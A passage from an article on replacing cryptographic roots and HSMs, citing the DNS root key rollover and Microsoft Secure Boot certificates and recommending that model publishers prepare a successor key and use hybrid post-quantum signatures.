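HSMs also have to be replaced, and their certification is often the first thing to expire. In September 2026, NIST moved the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list. The devices worked as before, and federal agencies could keep them in existing systems, but a buyer who needs current certification now has to buy an HSM validated to FIPS 140-3.

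The timing is awkward because many owners also want new algorithms. Vought tells agencies that their HSMs and key services must be able to hold both old and new types of key. A firmware update may be enough to add ML-DSA, but the new firmware needs its own validation, which takes 12 to 18 months according to the guide. The June executive order tells NIST to speed up validation. Hurst suggests that buyers ask a vendor to demonstrate how its device would change algorithms. This would show them before the purchase whether the circuit board would have to be replaced.

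Moving an old key to a new manufacturer's HSM is often impossible or risky, as eMudhra's failed transfer between two brands showed. PTI faced the same problem with the DNS root. It created a successor key in 2023, then learned that the maker of its HSMs was leaving the business. PTI abandoned the new key rather than start using one tied to discontinued devices. In April 2024, it created another in HSMs from Thales, while the key already in use stayed in the old devices until its retirement.

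PTI published the new key in January 2025 and set the switch for 11 October 2026. This gave software that checks DNS signatures 21 months to adopt the new key, mostly automatically, from announcements signed with the old one. The first two DNS root keys each signed for about eight years. ICANN, PTI's parent organization, had postponed the first replacement by a year because data suggested that some computers hadn't yet adopted the second key.

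Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates lasted longer. Microsoft issued the first set in 2011, and they expired between June and October 2026. It created replacements in 2023 and spent the following years getting them onto PCs through Windows updates and sometimes through new firmware from the manufacturer.

PCs without the new certificates still started up, because their firmware, unlike Firefox in 2019, generally ignores expiry dates. But Microsoft can't deliver new protections for the start-up process to a machine that trusts only the 2011 certificates, so these PCs gradually become less secure.

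The replacement also required keys that many people had expected never to use again. A PC accepts a new Microsoft key for updating its Secure Boot lists only if the manufacturer's platform key has signed it. Manufacturers that had kept their platform keys safe, as Manan and van der Hoeven advised, could sign Microsoft's new key for PCs they had sold years earlier. Those that had lost a platform key needed a firmware update for each affected model.

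### Preparing a successor at the first ceremony

These cases suggest that one root can last 8 to 15 years if its owner starts replacing it two or three years before the end. Twenty years is too optimistic for a key created now, given the deadlines for retiring RSA and elliptic curves and the short history of their replacements. A theft or a mathematical discovery may also force a publisher to replace its root without warning, so it should create the successor at the first ceremony, when users are about to save a key anyway.

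The cheapest version adds one line to what users save:

1. The group creates the current root in one HSM and backs it up.
2. It creates the successor in a second HSM, with a different algorithm and preferably from a different manufacturer. The successor's backups go to another site.
3. The publisher releases the current root's certificate together with the *digest* of the successor's public key. The public key itself stays in the safe.
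4. Users save both. Their software accepts releases only under the current root.
5. If the current root fails, the successor signs a notice that retires it. Users check that the successor's public key matches the digest they saved, and then trust the successor.

Someone who steals the current root key can't sign a convincing rival announcement, because they don't have the successor's private key and can't produce another public key that matches the saved digest. The successor's private key needs as much protection as the current root key, since whoever steals it could retire the genuine root.

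Publishing only the digest also protects the successor from mathematical attacks, because an attacker needs the public key to start computing the private one. If no suitable HSM supports SLH-DSA, even an RSA-4096 successor would be safe from these attacks while its public key stayed hidden. After revealing that key, the publisher should promptly use the successor to introduce a stronger one.

A second small HSM and another safe cost $2,150 at the prices in the earlier budget. The seven participants are already in the room, so the extra staff time is small.

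A successor key kept in a safe doesn't protect against a break that nobody has announced. Governments and companies may know of a weakness for months before users hear of it, as in 2026, and an attacker has every reason to stay silent. The publisher therefore needs a second algorithm in daily use. In the method Vought's memo describes, the signer makes two signatures on the same data, one traditional and one post-quantum, and the user's software accepts the data only if both are valid, so a forger has to break both schemes.

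Vought warns agencies that such hybrids are complicated and should be temporary. That warning is fair for a government department with thousands of systems. A model publisher would add a second signature file to each monthly release, with a P-384 signature in one file and an ML-DSA-87 signature in the other, totaling 4,723 bytes. Each signature needs its own issuing key and root, so the publisher has to maintain two chains. It also has to give users a script that requires both signatures, because an attacker can delete the one they can't forge.

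Retiring the old root is the last step and the easiest to neglect. Hurst points out that adding a new root doesn't protect anyone who still trusts a forgeable old one. A user who saves the publisher's new certificate but keeps the old one will still accept models signed with the old key. The publisher has to re-sign the releases that people still use, then publish a date after which users should delete the old root and supply a version of its script that rejects the old root. Users who miss the notice can still rely on a list of approved digests they saved earlier, because a break in RSA or elliptic curves doesn't affect SHA-256.
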